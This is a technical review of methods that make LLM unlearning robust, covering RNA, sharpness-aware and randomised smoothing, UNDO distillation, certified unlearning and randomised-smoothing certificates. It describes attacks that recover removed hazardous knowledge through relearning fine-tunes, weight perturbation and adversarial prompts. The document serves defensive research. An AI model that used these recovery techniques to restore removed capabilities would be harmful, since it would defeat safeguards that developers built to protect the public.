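The experiment is also a reason for caution about the small rises in WMDP scores. All WMDP questions are multiple choice with four options, and RMU's apparent success in the Challenger test changed almost completely with the form of the question. RNA might reduce forgetting more in other formats. Putting the WMDP questions to both models as open questions and reversed ones would test this.

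### Independent tests of RNA

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) is the main follow-up from outside the original group. They tested eight RNA variants and twelve methods without RNA on WMDP, MUSE and TOFU, using four models from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen3-32B. They report that the variants "do not materially alter the main structural or behavioral trends".

Their accuracy tests use unmodified MMLU questions and so don't measure the effect of a single swapped-in word, which means this isn't a failed replication. But they do test something close to it, because they score MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security questions separately, and these questions naturally contain forget-tokens. They treat these subjects as *adjacent* knowledge, which lies near the hazardous material but should survive.

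The unlearned models without noise often do badly on them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy drops relative to the original model are:

| Method | Hazardous questions (WMDP) | Adjacent questions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| SimNPO | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| DPO | 9.3% | 6.6% |

Adaptive RMU damages a model's knowledge of biology and computer security almost as badly as the knowledge it targets. If forget-tokens acting as triggers caused much of this damage, and RNA weakened the triggers, the noisy variants should have done noticeably better on questions in these adjacent subjects. The overall pattern didn't change, which is mild evidence that RNA brings little benefit on such questions. The evidence is only mild because some of the damage must be real forgetting, which protection against triggers would not undo.

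Ataee and Triantafillou also look inside the models. For each weight, they square the gradient of the model's loss on a text and average over a set of texts 𝒞. Writing F̂(𝒞; θ) for the list of these averages, they compare the original weights θ with the unlearned weights θ′ by

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{\lVert \hat F(\mathcal{C};\theta)-\hat F(\mathcal{C};\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(\mathcal{C};\theta)\rVert}.$$

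A large value means that unlearning changed which weights matter for that kind of text. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the value was 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on ordinary Wikipedia text. A successful method would produce a much larger value on hazardous text than on adjacent text. RMU came closest on this model, but the difference was only about one percentage point.

This measurement is relevant to the idea that RNA's noise helps by slowing down the optimiser. A much slower run should change the model much less. The variants with noise showed the same structural trends, so a dramatic slowdown seems unlikely, at least in these experiments, though a slight one could easily go unnoticed.

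A second measurement tracks curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as each weight changes. The theory of label noise predicts that noisy targets lead training towards flatter solutions. A strong effect of that kind should show up in this measurement, but the measurement is too coarse to settle whether the prediction holds. Even RSV, which left Llama-3.1-8B practically unchanged by the first measure, showed curvature shifts of 22% to 27%, so an effect of a few per cent would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

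Two differences in the set-up limit the comparison with the original experiments. Dang and colleagues update layers 5 to 7 of the model directly, while Ataee and Triantafillou train small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) throughout the network, so with preference-based methods the layers above the noise can change as well.

The same twelve methods also produced changes several times larger on Zephyr-7B than on any of the other models. RSV had almost no effect elsewhere, but on Zephyr-7B it scored 17.58% on hazardous text and 16.98% on adjacent text. RMU left Qwen3-32B almost unchanged. A method that doesn't change a model causes no useful forgetting and no damage for RNA to repair. Most of the evidence for RNA comes from Zephyr-7B, so it would be risky to expect the gains there to carry over to a model four times its size.

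### Recovering the removed knowledge

Noise seems to make forgetting easier to reverse by further training, since the models that Dang and colleagues trained with RNA relearned faster. In four other recovery tests, including one that removed the direction unlearning adds to the activations, RNA had no consistent effect, helping with some combinations of method and attack and hurting with others.

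The faster relearning would fit Dang and colleagues' account of a blurred boundary. If the model separates hazardous from harmless text less sharply, a few training examples may be enough to move hazardous text back to the harmless side. A simpler possibility is that the models with noise had forgotten less before relearning. Their WMDP scores start a little higher, and their weights may have moved less from the original ones, so relearning would have less to undo. Comparing models with and without noise that start from the same WMDP score would help to separate the two explanations.

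How much this matters depends on how well the knowledge was hidden without noise, and RMU hid it badly. Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning attack on eleven of their Llama-3.1-8B models without RNA, using the same training budget for each. RMU regained 27.4 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions, and Adaptive RMU regained 30.2.

Those figures are nearly all of what the two models had lost. Several of the more destructive methods reduced the score to chance (25%), a relative drop of 55.1%, so the original model must have scored about 56%. RMU's relative drop of 48.4% is therefore about 27 points, and Adaptive RMU's drop of 53.9% is about 30.

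So an attacker who can train the model doesn't need RNA for a relearning attack to work. The noise may reduce the number of documents or training steps the attack requires, which could matter if the attacker has very few relevant documents. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, users can't carry out a relearning attack, and retain-robustness is the more practical concern.

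High resistance to relearning isn't always a good sign either. In the same experiment, Ataee and Triantafillou recovered at most 1.2 points from the three most destructive methods they attacked, because those models had already stopped working properly on ordinary text. A comparison of RNA with plain unlearning should therefore report both general ability and hazardous knowledge after the attack.

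### Adding harmless examples to the retain-set

Better training data may be a more direct way to stop models from reacting to forget-tokens, because RMU's usual retain-set contains few harmless uses of those words. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* introduces SUITE, a dataset that fills this kind of gap for historical events and public figures. Its retain-set includes questions that use words from the forget-set in another sense, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest point of the Mariana Trench. Other questions copy the form of the forget-set questions but ask about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

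The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Challenger disaster, first with an older dataset and then with SUITE. They count a fact as revealed if any wording of any question gets the model to state it. The retained score is average accuracy on held-out harmless questions, and the original model scores 51.1%.

| Method | Facts revealed, older data | Facts revealed, SUITE | Retained score, older data | Retained score, SUITE |
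|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

GradDiff and JensUn improved on both measures, which RNA failed to do on MUSE News. NPO forgot far more with almost no drop in its retained score. RMU kept more harmless knowledge but still revealed every fact under at least one wording, so better data didn't remove its dependence on the name.

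SUITE changes the forget-set as well as the retain-set, for instance by adding reversed questions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless examples. The test also covers just one small model and a narrow topic with 25 facts. Virology is much larger, and harmless questions about it are hard to write without bringing back some of the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. Li and colleagues had this problem when they tried harmless biology text as a retain-set for RMU.

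RNA avoids that problem because it needs no new text and no list of forget-tokens. Harmless questions from unrelated subjects might avoid it too. A developer could put virus names into the wrong answer options of algebra or history questions, train the model to match the reference model on them, and test it with forget-tokens left out of training. Such examples contain almost no virology for the model to relearn. They could also be combined with RNA, so one experiment could compare the examples alone, the noise alone and both together at the same WMDP score.

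## Noise in the weights

Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) affects the weights only indirectly, through noisy training targets. Other methods perturb the weights directly, usually to improve forget-robustness. An attacker who relearns removed knowledge does so by changing the weights, so a developer can train the model to stay unlearned when its weights change slightly. Weight noise can also damage knowledge that unlearning failed to remove, before further training repairs the model. With enough noise, a developer can prove that the final model hardly depends on the deleted data.

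### Smoothing the forget loss

Ordinary unlearning lowers the forget loss ℓ_f at one setting of the weights θ. A relearning attack shifts the weights by some δ, and if the forget loss rises steeply around θ, a small shift is enough to bring back the removed answers. The group behind SimNPO proposed a remedy. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, minimise the forget loss at the worst point nearby:

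$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

The retain loss ℓ_r stays as it was. This is an application of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which researchers first developed to help models generalise to new data. Finding the exact worst shift would take too long, so SAM treats the loss as linear within the small distance ρ. The worst direction is then the gradient g of the forget loss:

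$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad \ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert g\rVert .$$

SAM therefore penalises steep slopes. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ along g and computes the forget gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient plus the ordinary retain gradient.

The random version, called randomised smoothing, averages over Gaussian shifts instead of searching for the worst one:

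$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\big]\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Random shifts go uphill as often as downhill, so the slope cancels out and only the curvature remains. Fan and colleagues estimate the average from three draws per step.

In a model with 7 billion weights, a random shift is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Its component along the gradient is typically about 1/84,000 of its length. To first order, a worst-case shift of length 0.01 (the value Fan and colleagues use for ρ) therefore changes the forget loss as much as a typical random shift of length 840. Relearning also follows gradients, so random draws are probably an inefficient way to prepare a model for it.

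### Random and worst-case smoothing on WMDP

Fan and colleagues added both kinds of smoothing to NPO and applied the result to Zephyr-7B. They then retrained the models on a few forget-set texts and averaged the results over five random selections. They also tried weight averaging, which adds no noise and averages the weights from several points late in training. All columns after the first give accuracy on WMDP biology, where lower is better.

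| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 texts, one pass | 40 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO + random smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

After one training pass over 20 texts, random smoothing holds accuracy on hazardous questions to 35%, compared with 43% for plain NPO. After three passes over the same texts, its advantage over plain NPO shrinks from eight points to five, while SAM's grows from 13 to 22.

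Weight averaging does better than random noise after one pass over 20 texts and about as well after three passes, and it keeps five more points of MMLU. Random noise is clearly ahead only with 40 texts. Averaging needs no extra gradient computations, so it is probably the better first choice for a developer who wants an improvement with little added computation.

All four models also did much worse on MMLU after unlearning. The original Zephyr-7B scores about 58%, and NPO without smoothing scored 14 points lower. RMU still scored 57% in the same experiments, but SAM hardly helped it resist relearning. After one pass of training on 20 texts, its score on hazardous knowledge was 61% without SAM and 58% with it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers, while an attacker can change all of them.

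Random smoothing did better against adversarial prompts. When Fan and colleagues searched for text that would elicit the removed answers, plain NPO lost much of its forgetting, while NPO with SAM or random smoothing lost none. The attacker in this test can't change the weights, so smoothing over weights seems to have made the model less sensitive to its input as well.

### What smoothing protects on MUSE

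On MUSE, Fan and colleagues compared plain NPO only with SAM, so the benchmark provides no evidence about random smoothing. The scores after relearning are:

| Forgotten material | Original model | NPO, relearned | NPO + SAM, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, exact wording | 99.6 | 67.5 | 58.4 |
| Harry Potter, facts | 58.3 | 45.3 | 38.3 |
| BBC News, exact wording | 58.3 | 56.6 | 51.5 |
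| BBC News, facts | 62.9 | 57.6 | 54.7 |

SAM lowers every score, but the attack still recovers most of the material. On the news articles, it restores 88% of the original model's score for exact wording.

A larger ρ doesn't always give more protection, and it can damage the knowledge the model is meant to retain. With ρ = 0.1 on the Harry Potter books, the relearned score for exact wording fell further, to 53.0, but the score for facts rose slightly to 40.5. The score for retained knowledge before the attack also dropped, from 35.5 to 23.9. Fan and colleagues write that such large disturbances prevent effective forgetting, but their results show complete forgetting before the attack at every ρ they tried.

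The min-max formula doesn't guarantee protection against every attacker who moves the weights by less than ρ, because SAM only approximates the inner maximum. A real attack also moves the weights much further than ρ. The first step of the Adam optimiser moves each weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a step across 7 billion weights has a length of about 0.84, more than 80 times ρ. Relearning leaves the protected neighbourhood on its first step, so any benefit depends on the loss staying flat much further out than the training required.

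*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) extends the worst-case approach to representations. Its method, PRISM, first trains a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to separate harmful from harmless text. Training on worst-case disturbances of those states makes the probe more robust. PRISM then unlearns with an NPO-style loss plus a term that moves forget-set representations well into the probe's harmless region, and it applies SAM to the sum. It also removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient, so that to first order a forgetting step doesn't raise the retain loss.

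After 100 relearning steps on the Harry Potter books, PRISM scored 6.8 for exact wording, against 15.6 for NPO with SAM and 20.6 for plain NPO. Their scores for facts were close, at 33.0, 35.4 and 34.1 respectively. Removing only the weight smoothing from PRISM raised its score for exact wording to 16.7 but barely changed its score for facts, which was 32.3. In this test, smoothing the weights mainly made it harder to recover the text of the books. That is useful for copyright, but the result is much less encouraging for hazardous knowledge, where the facts themselves are the problem.

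PRISM kept more harmless knowledge than NPO with SAM (49.6 against 32.8 before relearning). But Yan and colleagues also ran XSTest, which checks for excessive refusals, on models that had unlearned hazardous biology. The original Llama-2-7B refused 88% of the prompts, and the versions unlearned with NPO, NPO with SAM and PRISM refused all of them. Because plain NPO also refused every prompt, the extra refusals can't be attributed to smoothing, though smoothing didn't reduce them.

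SAM also helps with unlearning outside language models. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that SAM improved several unlearning methods for image classifiers and made the forgetting more resistant to relearning.

### Noisier optimisers

Random smoothing can also enter through the optimiser. A *zeroth-order* optimiser never computes a gradient directly. It shifts the weights in a random direction u, measures the loss on both sides, and uses the difference to decide how far to move along u. On average, this gives exactly the gradient of a randomly smoothed loss:

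$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{\ell(\theta+\mu u)-\ell(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[\ell(\theta+\mu u)\big],\qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, use this connection to explain why cruder optimisers often produce forgetting that is harder to undo. In one test, they unlearned MUSE texts with NPO and then rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to make a model smaller. Rounding disturbs every weight slightly and can accidentally restore forgotten text. It undid less of the forgetting in models unlearned with a version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each update than in models unlearned with ordinary Adam. Sophia, an optimiser that also uses curvature, gave the least robust forgetting.

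Zeroth-order updates are too imprecise to unlearn well alone, so Lang and colleagues combine them with ordinary gradient steps.

Noise in training doesn't always make forgetting last. RNA also makes the gradients noisier, but Dang and colleagues' RNA models relearned faster than models without it. One possible reason RNA didn't make forgetting last is that its noise enters only the retain term, so it doesn't smooth the forget loss.

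A defence's effectiveness also depends on the attacker's optimiser. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) develops a defence by analysing attackers who use plain gradient descent. When the attacker used Adam on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, this defence was about as vulnerable as older methods. Anyone testing a smoothed model should therefore let the attacker try several optimisers and learning rates.

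### Damaging the weights and repairing them

Smoothing is meant to protect a model that may still contain the removed knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) try to destroy the knowledge instead, because they found that even perfect behaviour doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second one, the *oracle*, on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly on both languages. When they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to match the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The bilingual model's weights must still have contained something useful for learning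 Korean that didn't show in its outputs.

This suggests a remedy. A developer can unlearn as usual, then train a fresh model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one, a process called *distillation*. The new model learns only what the unlearned one still shows in its outputs. Distillation from scratch is expensive, though, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the existing weights only partly:

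1. An ordinary unlearning method produces a suppressed model with weights θ_sup.
2. The developer copies the suppressed model, shrinks the copy's weights and adds random noise N:

$$\theta_{\text{pert}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{sup}}+\alpha\beta N .$$

3. The damaged copy learns to match the suppressed model's output probabilities on general text, which repairs its useful abilities.

The noise N is drawn the way a new model's random starting weights usually are. The parameter α sets how much of the old model remains in the copy, and β sets the size of the noise. The copy is identical to the old model when α = 0, and it is a newly initialized model when α and β are both 1.

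UNDO and RNA both train one model to match another. UNDO adds noise to the student's weights before this training and leaves the target clean, while RNA starts from intact weights and adds noise to the target.

### The price of repair

More damage makes relearning harder, but the repair also takes longer. Lee and colleagues measured this tradeoff by varying α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β fixed at 0.1. They trained each damaged copy until it regained at least 95% of the suppressed model's useful performance or had gone through the original training data once. They then attacked it for 500 steps with ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result.

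For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for the repair, with a noticeable gain already at α = 0.2. In a second experiment, where a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, meaningful gains began at around α = 0.55. At α = 0.6, the repair needed about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering would require checking all of it.

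The noise seems to contribute little to the damage. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the old weights by 0.4 and adds 0.06 of N. If trained weights are about as large as fresh random ones, the noise is only 15% as large as the shrunken weights, so most of the damage comes from the shrinking. This fits the experiments, in which changing β had much less effect than changing α, except at very low α.

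Lee and colleagues dropped the noise for the WMDP tests on Gemma-2-2B. They set α = 0.25 and β = 0, which only shrinks every weight by a quarter. UNDO made relearning harder in these tests, but this is evidence for shrinking and distilling, not for noise.

The repair also fell short. Gemma-2-2B's MMLU scores after distillation were:

| α (with β = 0) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
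| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well in the small experiments, the model performed no better than chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of distillation data, 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Gemma-2-2B was originally trained on. That's plausible, since the small models needed a fifth or more of their training data at the same α. But with this little data, SAM and other methods reached a trade-off between robust forgetting and MMLU similar to UNDO's. These runs don't show whether UNDO would do better than the other methods on a large model with full-scale distillation.

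UNDO probably doesn't help with stray forget-tokens. The damaged copy is trained to imitate the suppressed model, so if that model gives a wrong answer when a virus name appears in an algebra question, distillation trains the copy to make the same mistake. The general text used for the repair may contain few such questions, which would make the copy's behaviour on them hard to predict. Running perturbed MMLU before and after the repair would settle this with little compute.

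Attackers can use weight noise too. In some of the WMDP attacks, Lee and colleagues slightly shrank and perturbed the unlearned model's weights (α = 0.05) before relearning. RepNoise, a rival defence that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text during training, resisted other attacks better but was much more vulnerable to this one.

### A certificate for forgetting

Neither smoothing nor UNDO has been proven to remove the knowledge. *Certified unlearning* does offer a proof, but it is about training data rather than knowledge.

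Let A be the algorithm that trained the model on a dataset D, let D_f be the part to delete, and let U be the unlearning procedure. The definition compares U's result with that of a reference procedure Ā that never receives D_f. U provides (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set O of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,D_f)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar A(D\setminus D_f)\in O]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, mostly use a reference that trains without D_f and then runs the same unlearning procedure on the result. The definition comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result.

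With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an outcome that has a 1% chance under the reference procedure has at most about a 2.7% chance after unlearning. The outcome can be anything that depends on the finished weights, including the result of an attack. If an attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a fixed set of texts, the attack's chance of success is at most e^ε times its chance against a model that never trained on the deleted data, plus δ. Testing a few relearning attacks could not establish this bound. The bound applies to the model itself, unlike certificates that limit how far an output can change.

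The definition doesn't protect retained ability, because a procedure that discards the model and returns random weights satisfies it with ε = δ = 0. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, also note that the guarantee covers indistinguishability and not usefulness.

### How clipping and noise produce the guarantee

The procedure is called noisy fine-tuning. It trains the model a little further on the retained data only, while limiting how far the weights can move and adding noise at every step. *Clipping* a vector to radius C, written Π_C, shortens the vector to length C if it is longer and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting from the trained weights x̂, Koloskova and colleagues compute

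$$x_0=\Pi_{C_0}(\hat x),\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-\gamma\big(\Pi_{C_1}(g_t)+\lambda x_t\big)+\xi_{t+1},\qquad \xi_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here g_t is the gradient on retained data, γ is the step size and λ is the strength of weight decay.

To see why this works, imagine two runs without weight decay, one from a model trained on all the data and one from a model that never had the deleted part. Clipping the starting weights puts the two models at most 2C₀ apart. Their gradients can differ at every step because the weights differ, but clipping means that each step adds at most 2γC₁ to the gap. After T steps, the gap without noise is at most 2(C₀ + γC₁T). The T noise draws together have a standard deviation of σ√T in each coordinate, and they must be large enough to hide that gap. The theorem makes this exact:

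$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+\gamma C_1T)^2 .$$

The argument does not require the loss to be smooth or convex. This is its main advance over earlier certificates, which either covered only simpler models or needed constants that nobody can calculate for a modern network.

The noise per step is smallest at T = C₀/(γC₁). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight over the whole run has a standard deviation of about 20C₀, though the entire clipped weight vector started with a length of at most C₀. In practice, Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula that needs less noise. Weight decay also keeps the noise from building up. But for the same σ, each noise vector is about 590 times longer in a model with 7 billion weights than in their CIFAR-10 network, which has 20,000.

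A variant called *model clipping* limits the length of the whole weight vector after every step instead of limiting the gradient. It needs fewer steps than gradient clipping but may need more noise in each.

### What the certificate costs in accuracy

Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from that network and then fine-tuned it normally. The network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 50% after 23, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 passes. The noisy phase had destroyed nearly all of the network's accuracy, but they conclude from the quick recovery that useful information survived.

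The settings of the plotted run give reason to doubt this. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, weight decay halves the weights at every step, so after 30 steps the original weights have shrunk by a factor of about a billion. Each clipped gradient step has length at most 0.1, while each noise vector has length about 35. Almost nothing of the old model can be left in the weights. The quick recovery may mean that noise of this size is a good starting point for training. Starting the retraining run from random noise of the same size would test that.

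A thought experiment by Dolgova and Stich supports the same conclusion. The theorem's worst-case guarantee holds for any two starting models, even if one is random. If noisy fine-tuning reliably turned a trained model into a good certified one in a few steps, it would have to do nearly as well from random weights in the same number of steps. It would then be a faster way to train from scratch. So a worst-case certificate can't guarantee both good accuracy and a real saving over retraining.

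The model may also fail to recover from the collapse. Dolgova and Stich applied standard noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image model with the same basic architecture as language models. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover in 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Spreading the noise over subspaces

Dolgova and Stich's remedy is to disturb only part of the model at a time. They split the space of weights into k mutually perpendicular subspaces, or *blocks*, and write the weights as

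$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{k}A_iB_i,$$

where the fixed matrix A_i defines block i and B_i holds the model's coordinates in it. Noisy fine-tuning runs on B₁ while everything else stays frozen, then on B₂, and so on. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model follows at the end.

The variance σ² stays the same, but each noise vector now covers only d/k dimensions, so its length falls by a factor of √k, to about 32% of the original with ten blocks. Every weight still receives noise eventually. The advantage is that the gradient steps can adapt one disturbed block to the others before the next block receives noise. The privacy losses of the blocks add up, but the clipping radii also shrink by roughly √k for evenly sized random blocks, which keeps the total within the same (ε, δ) budget.

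Dolgova and Stich also replace the worst-case starting distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the two trained models, which reduces the noise required. They train ten pairs of models that differ only in whether the deletion was made, measure the distance within each pair, and choose a high value from the results. The resulting certificate is valid only if the estimate holds, and a different kind of deletion requires a new estimate.

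Combining the estimated distance with block-by-block noise gave a smaller accuracy drop and a stronger recovery on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 than using the estimated distance but adding noise to all the weights at once. Splitting the weights into two, four or ten blocks worked about equally well. In a test that deleted a whole class of CIFAR-10 images, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy in under a minute, compared with 86.1% after 46 minutes of retraining.

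### Certificates for large language models

Neither paper certifies a language model. Their experiments use image classifiers with at most about 11 million weights. Koloskova and colleagues name the number of dimensions as an obstacle to larger models, and in 2026 Dolgova and Stich still say that certified unlearning has limited practical scalability for very large models. It remains unclear whether anyone has obtained an (ε, δ) certificate of this kind for a large language model by another method.

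The distance estimate would be hard to apply to language models because it requires repeated training with and without the deleted data. A developer with enough compute to train ten such pairs could retrain the model instead.

An alternative is to train the model with differential privacy from the start, which covers later deletions without further noise. But the guarantee weakens quickly as more records are deleted. A guarantee of (ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, ke^{kε}δ) for k records. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the second parameter exceeds 1 at ten records, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

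It might be more realistic to add noise to only a small part of the model. Koloskova and colleagues froze a network pretrained on public images and applied noisy fine-tuning only to three new layers on top. The certificate covered the whole model because the frozen part had never been trained on the data to be deleted. A company could freeze a public language model and train small added layers on its customers' records. When a customer asks for deletion, the company would need to add noise only to those layers.

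A deletion certificate would suit privacy requests much better than the removal of hazardous knowledge. A certificate for deleting 1,000 virology papers compares the model with one trained on everything except those papers. If textbooks and other papers in the training data contain the same facts, the comparison model is trained on them too, and the certified model may answer questions about them just as well as before. To remove the subject itself, the developer would have to find every training document that covers it.

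## Noise in the activations while the model is in use

A developer can also add fresh noise to a model's activations every time it answers a question. RNA adds noise only in training, so its robustness theorem doesn't apply to the finished model. Noise at run time does allow a certificate, which guarantees that no shift in a representation within a given distance can change the answer. But it makes answers slower and usually less accurate, and in an unlearned model it could disturb the forgetting.

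### Randomised smoothing

The standard certificate comes from work on image classifiers by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times with new noise. Its answer is the class that f returns most often:

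$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+n)=c\big],\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at x + δ for every shift δ shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f could be the upper part of a language model. For a multiple-choice question, x would be the representation at layer 7, f would be everything above that layer, and the classes would be the four answer letters. The first seven layers would run only once per question.

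The proof is easiest with two possible answers, A and B. Adding noise surrounds x with a cloud of points, and f returns A on a share p_A of the cloud. A shift δ moves the whole cloud. How far can A's share fall? The worst possible f returns A where the old cloud is dense compared with the new one. The ratio of the two densities depends only on the position along δ, so this f divides space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, and the shift moves the cloud's centre towards it by ‖δ‖. A's share after the shift is therefore at least

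$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two answers, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the two bounds meet at ‖δ‖ = R.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius can't be improved without knowing more about f, because for any longer shift, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B changes its answer.

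### What the developer has to sample

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the developer has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy runs to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for p_A. They then set p_B to one minus that limit. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. It took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

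Predicting without a certificate takes much less compute. With 100 runs, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on the 12% of images where the vote was too close. With 10,000 runs, it abstained on 1%.

The number of runs also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 runs agree, the lower confidence limit for p_A is still slightly below 1, so the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ.

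### The radius at layer 7

Suppose a developer adds noise at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B with a variance of 0.03, one of the values in the RNA experiments if ν is a variance. Then σ = 0.173. If the model gives its usual answer in 90% of noisy runs and one other answer in the remaining 10%, the radius is

$$R=\frac{0.173}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx0.22 .$$

A random shift with standard deviation τ in each of 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 64τ. It stays inside the radius only if τ is below about 0.0035, or 2% of σ, so the defence must add noise about fifty times as large as the shift it protects against.

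The requirement is even stricter for a whole question, because a forget-token also shifts the representations of all later tokens. If there are 50 such tokens and the noise covers all of them, the shift has 204,800 coordinates, and its spread must stay below about 0.3% of σ for the same p_A and p_B.

RMU's usual target has length 6.5, so a forget-token that triggered the full push could move a representation about 30 times as far as R. Raising σ enough to certify against that push wouldn't work, because the model would have to answer correctly from almost pure noise. Even with 100,000 unanimous runs, σ would have to be at least 1.7, which makes the noise vector more than 16 times as long as a typical representation.

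The certificate also covers shifts of a given length in the representation, but a developer wants to know how particular words affect the answer. To apply the certificate to a forget-token, someone has to run the question with the token in it and measure how far the representation moves. They could then compare the answers with and without the token directly. The certificate would be useful if measurements on some forget-tokens reliably limited how far the others could move the representation, including ones nobody had thought to test.

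### What an average-case bound could add

The radius is small because it protects against the most harmful direction, and a random shift has only about 1/64 of its length in any one direction. Suppose f has a flat boundary at distance 0.22. A random shift with spread τ moves the representation towards the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation τ. If τ is half of σ, the majority answer changes in 0.5% of cases, although the shift is typically 25 times as long as R.

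Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so this isn't a guarantee, but a weaker average-case bound holds for any f. If the shift is Gaussian and independent of the noise, the two add up to a single Gaussian with variance σ² + τ² in each coordinate. The worst f returns the usual answer only within a certain distance of x, because samples with the larger variance mostly lie further out. With p_A = 0.99, τ = 0.1σ and a width of 4,096, a noisy run departs from the usual answer at most about 3% of the time, averaged over shifts. The majority can change only for shifts where at least half the runs depart, so it changes for at most about 6% of shifts. For the same p_A and width, the worst-case radius guarantees nothing once τ exceeds 0.036σ.

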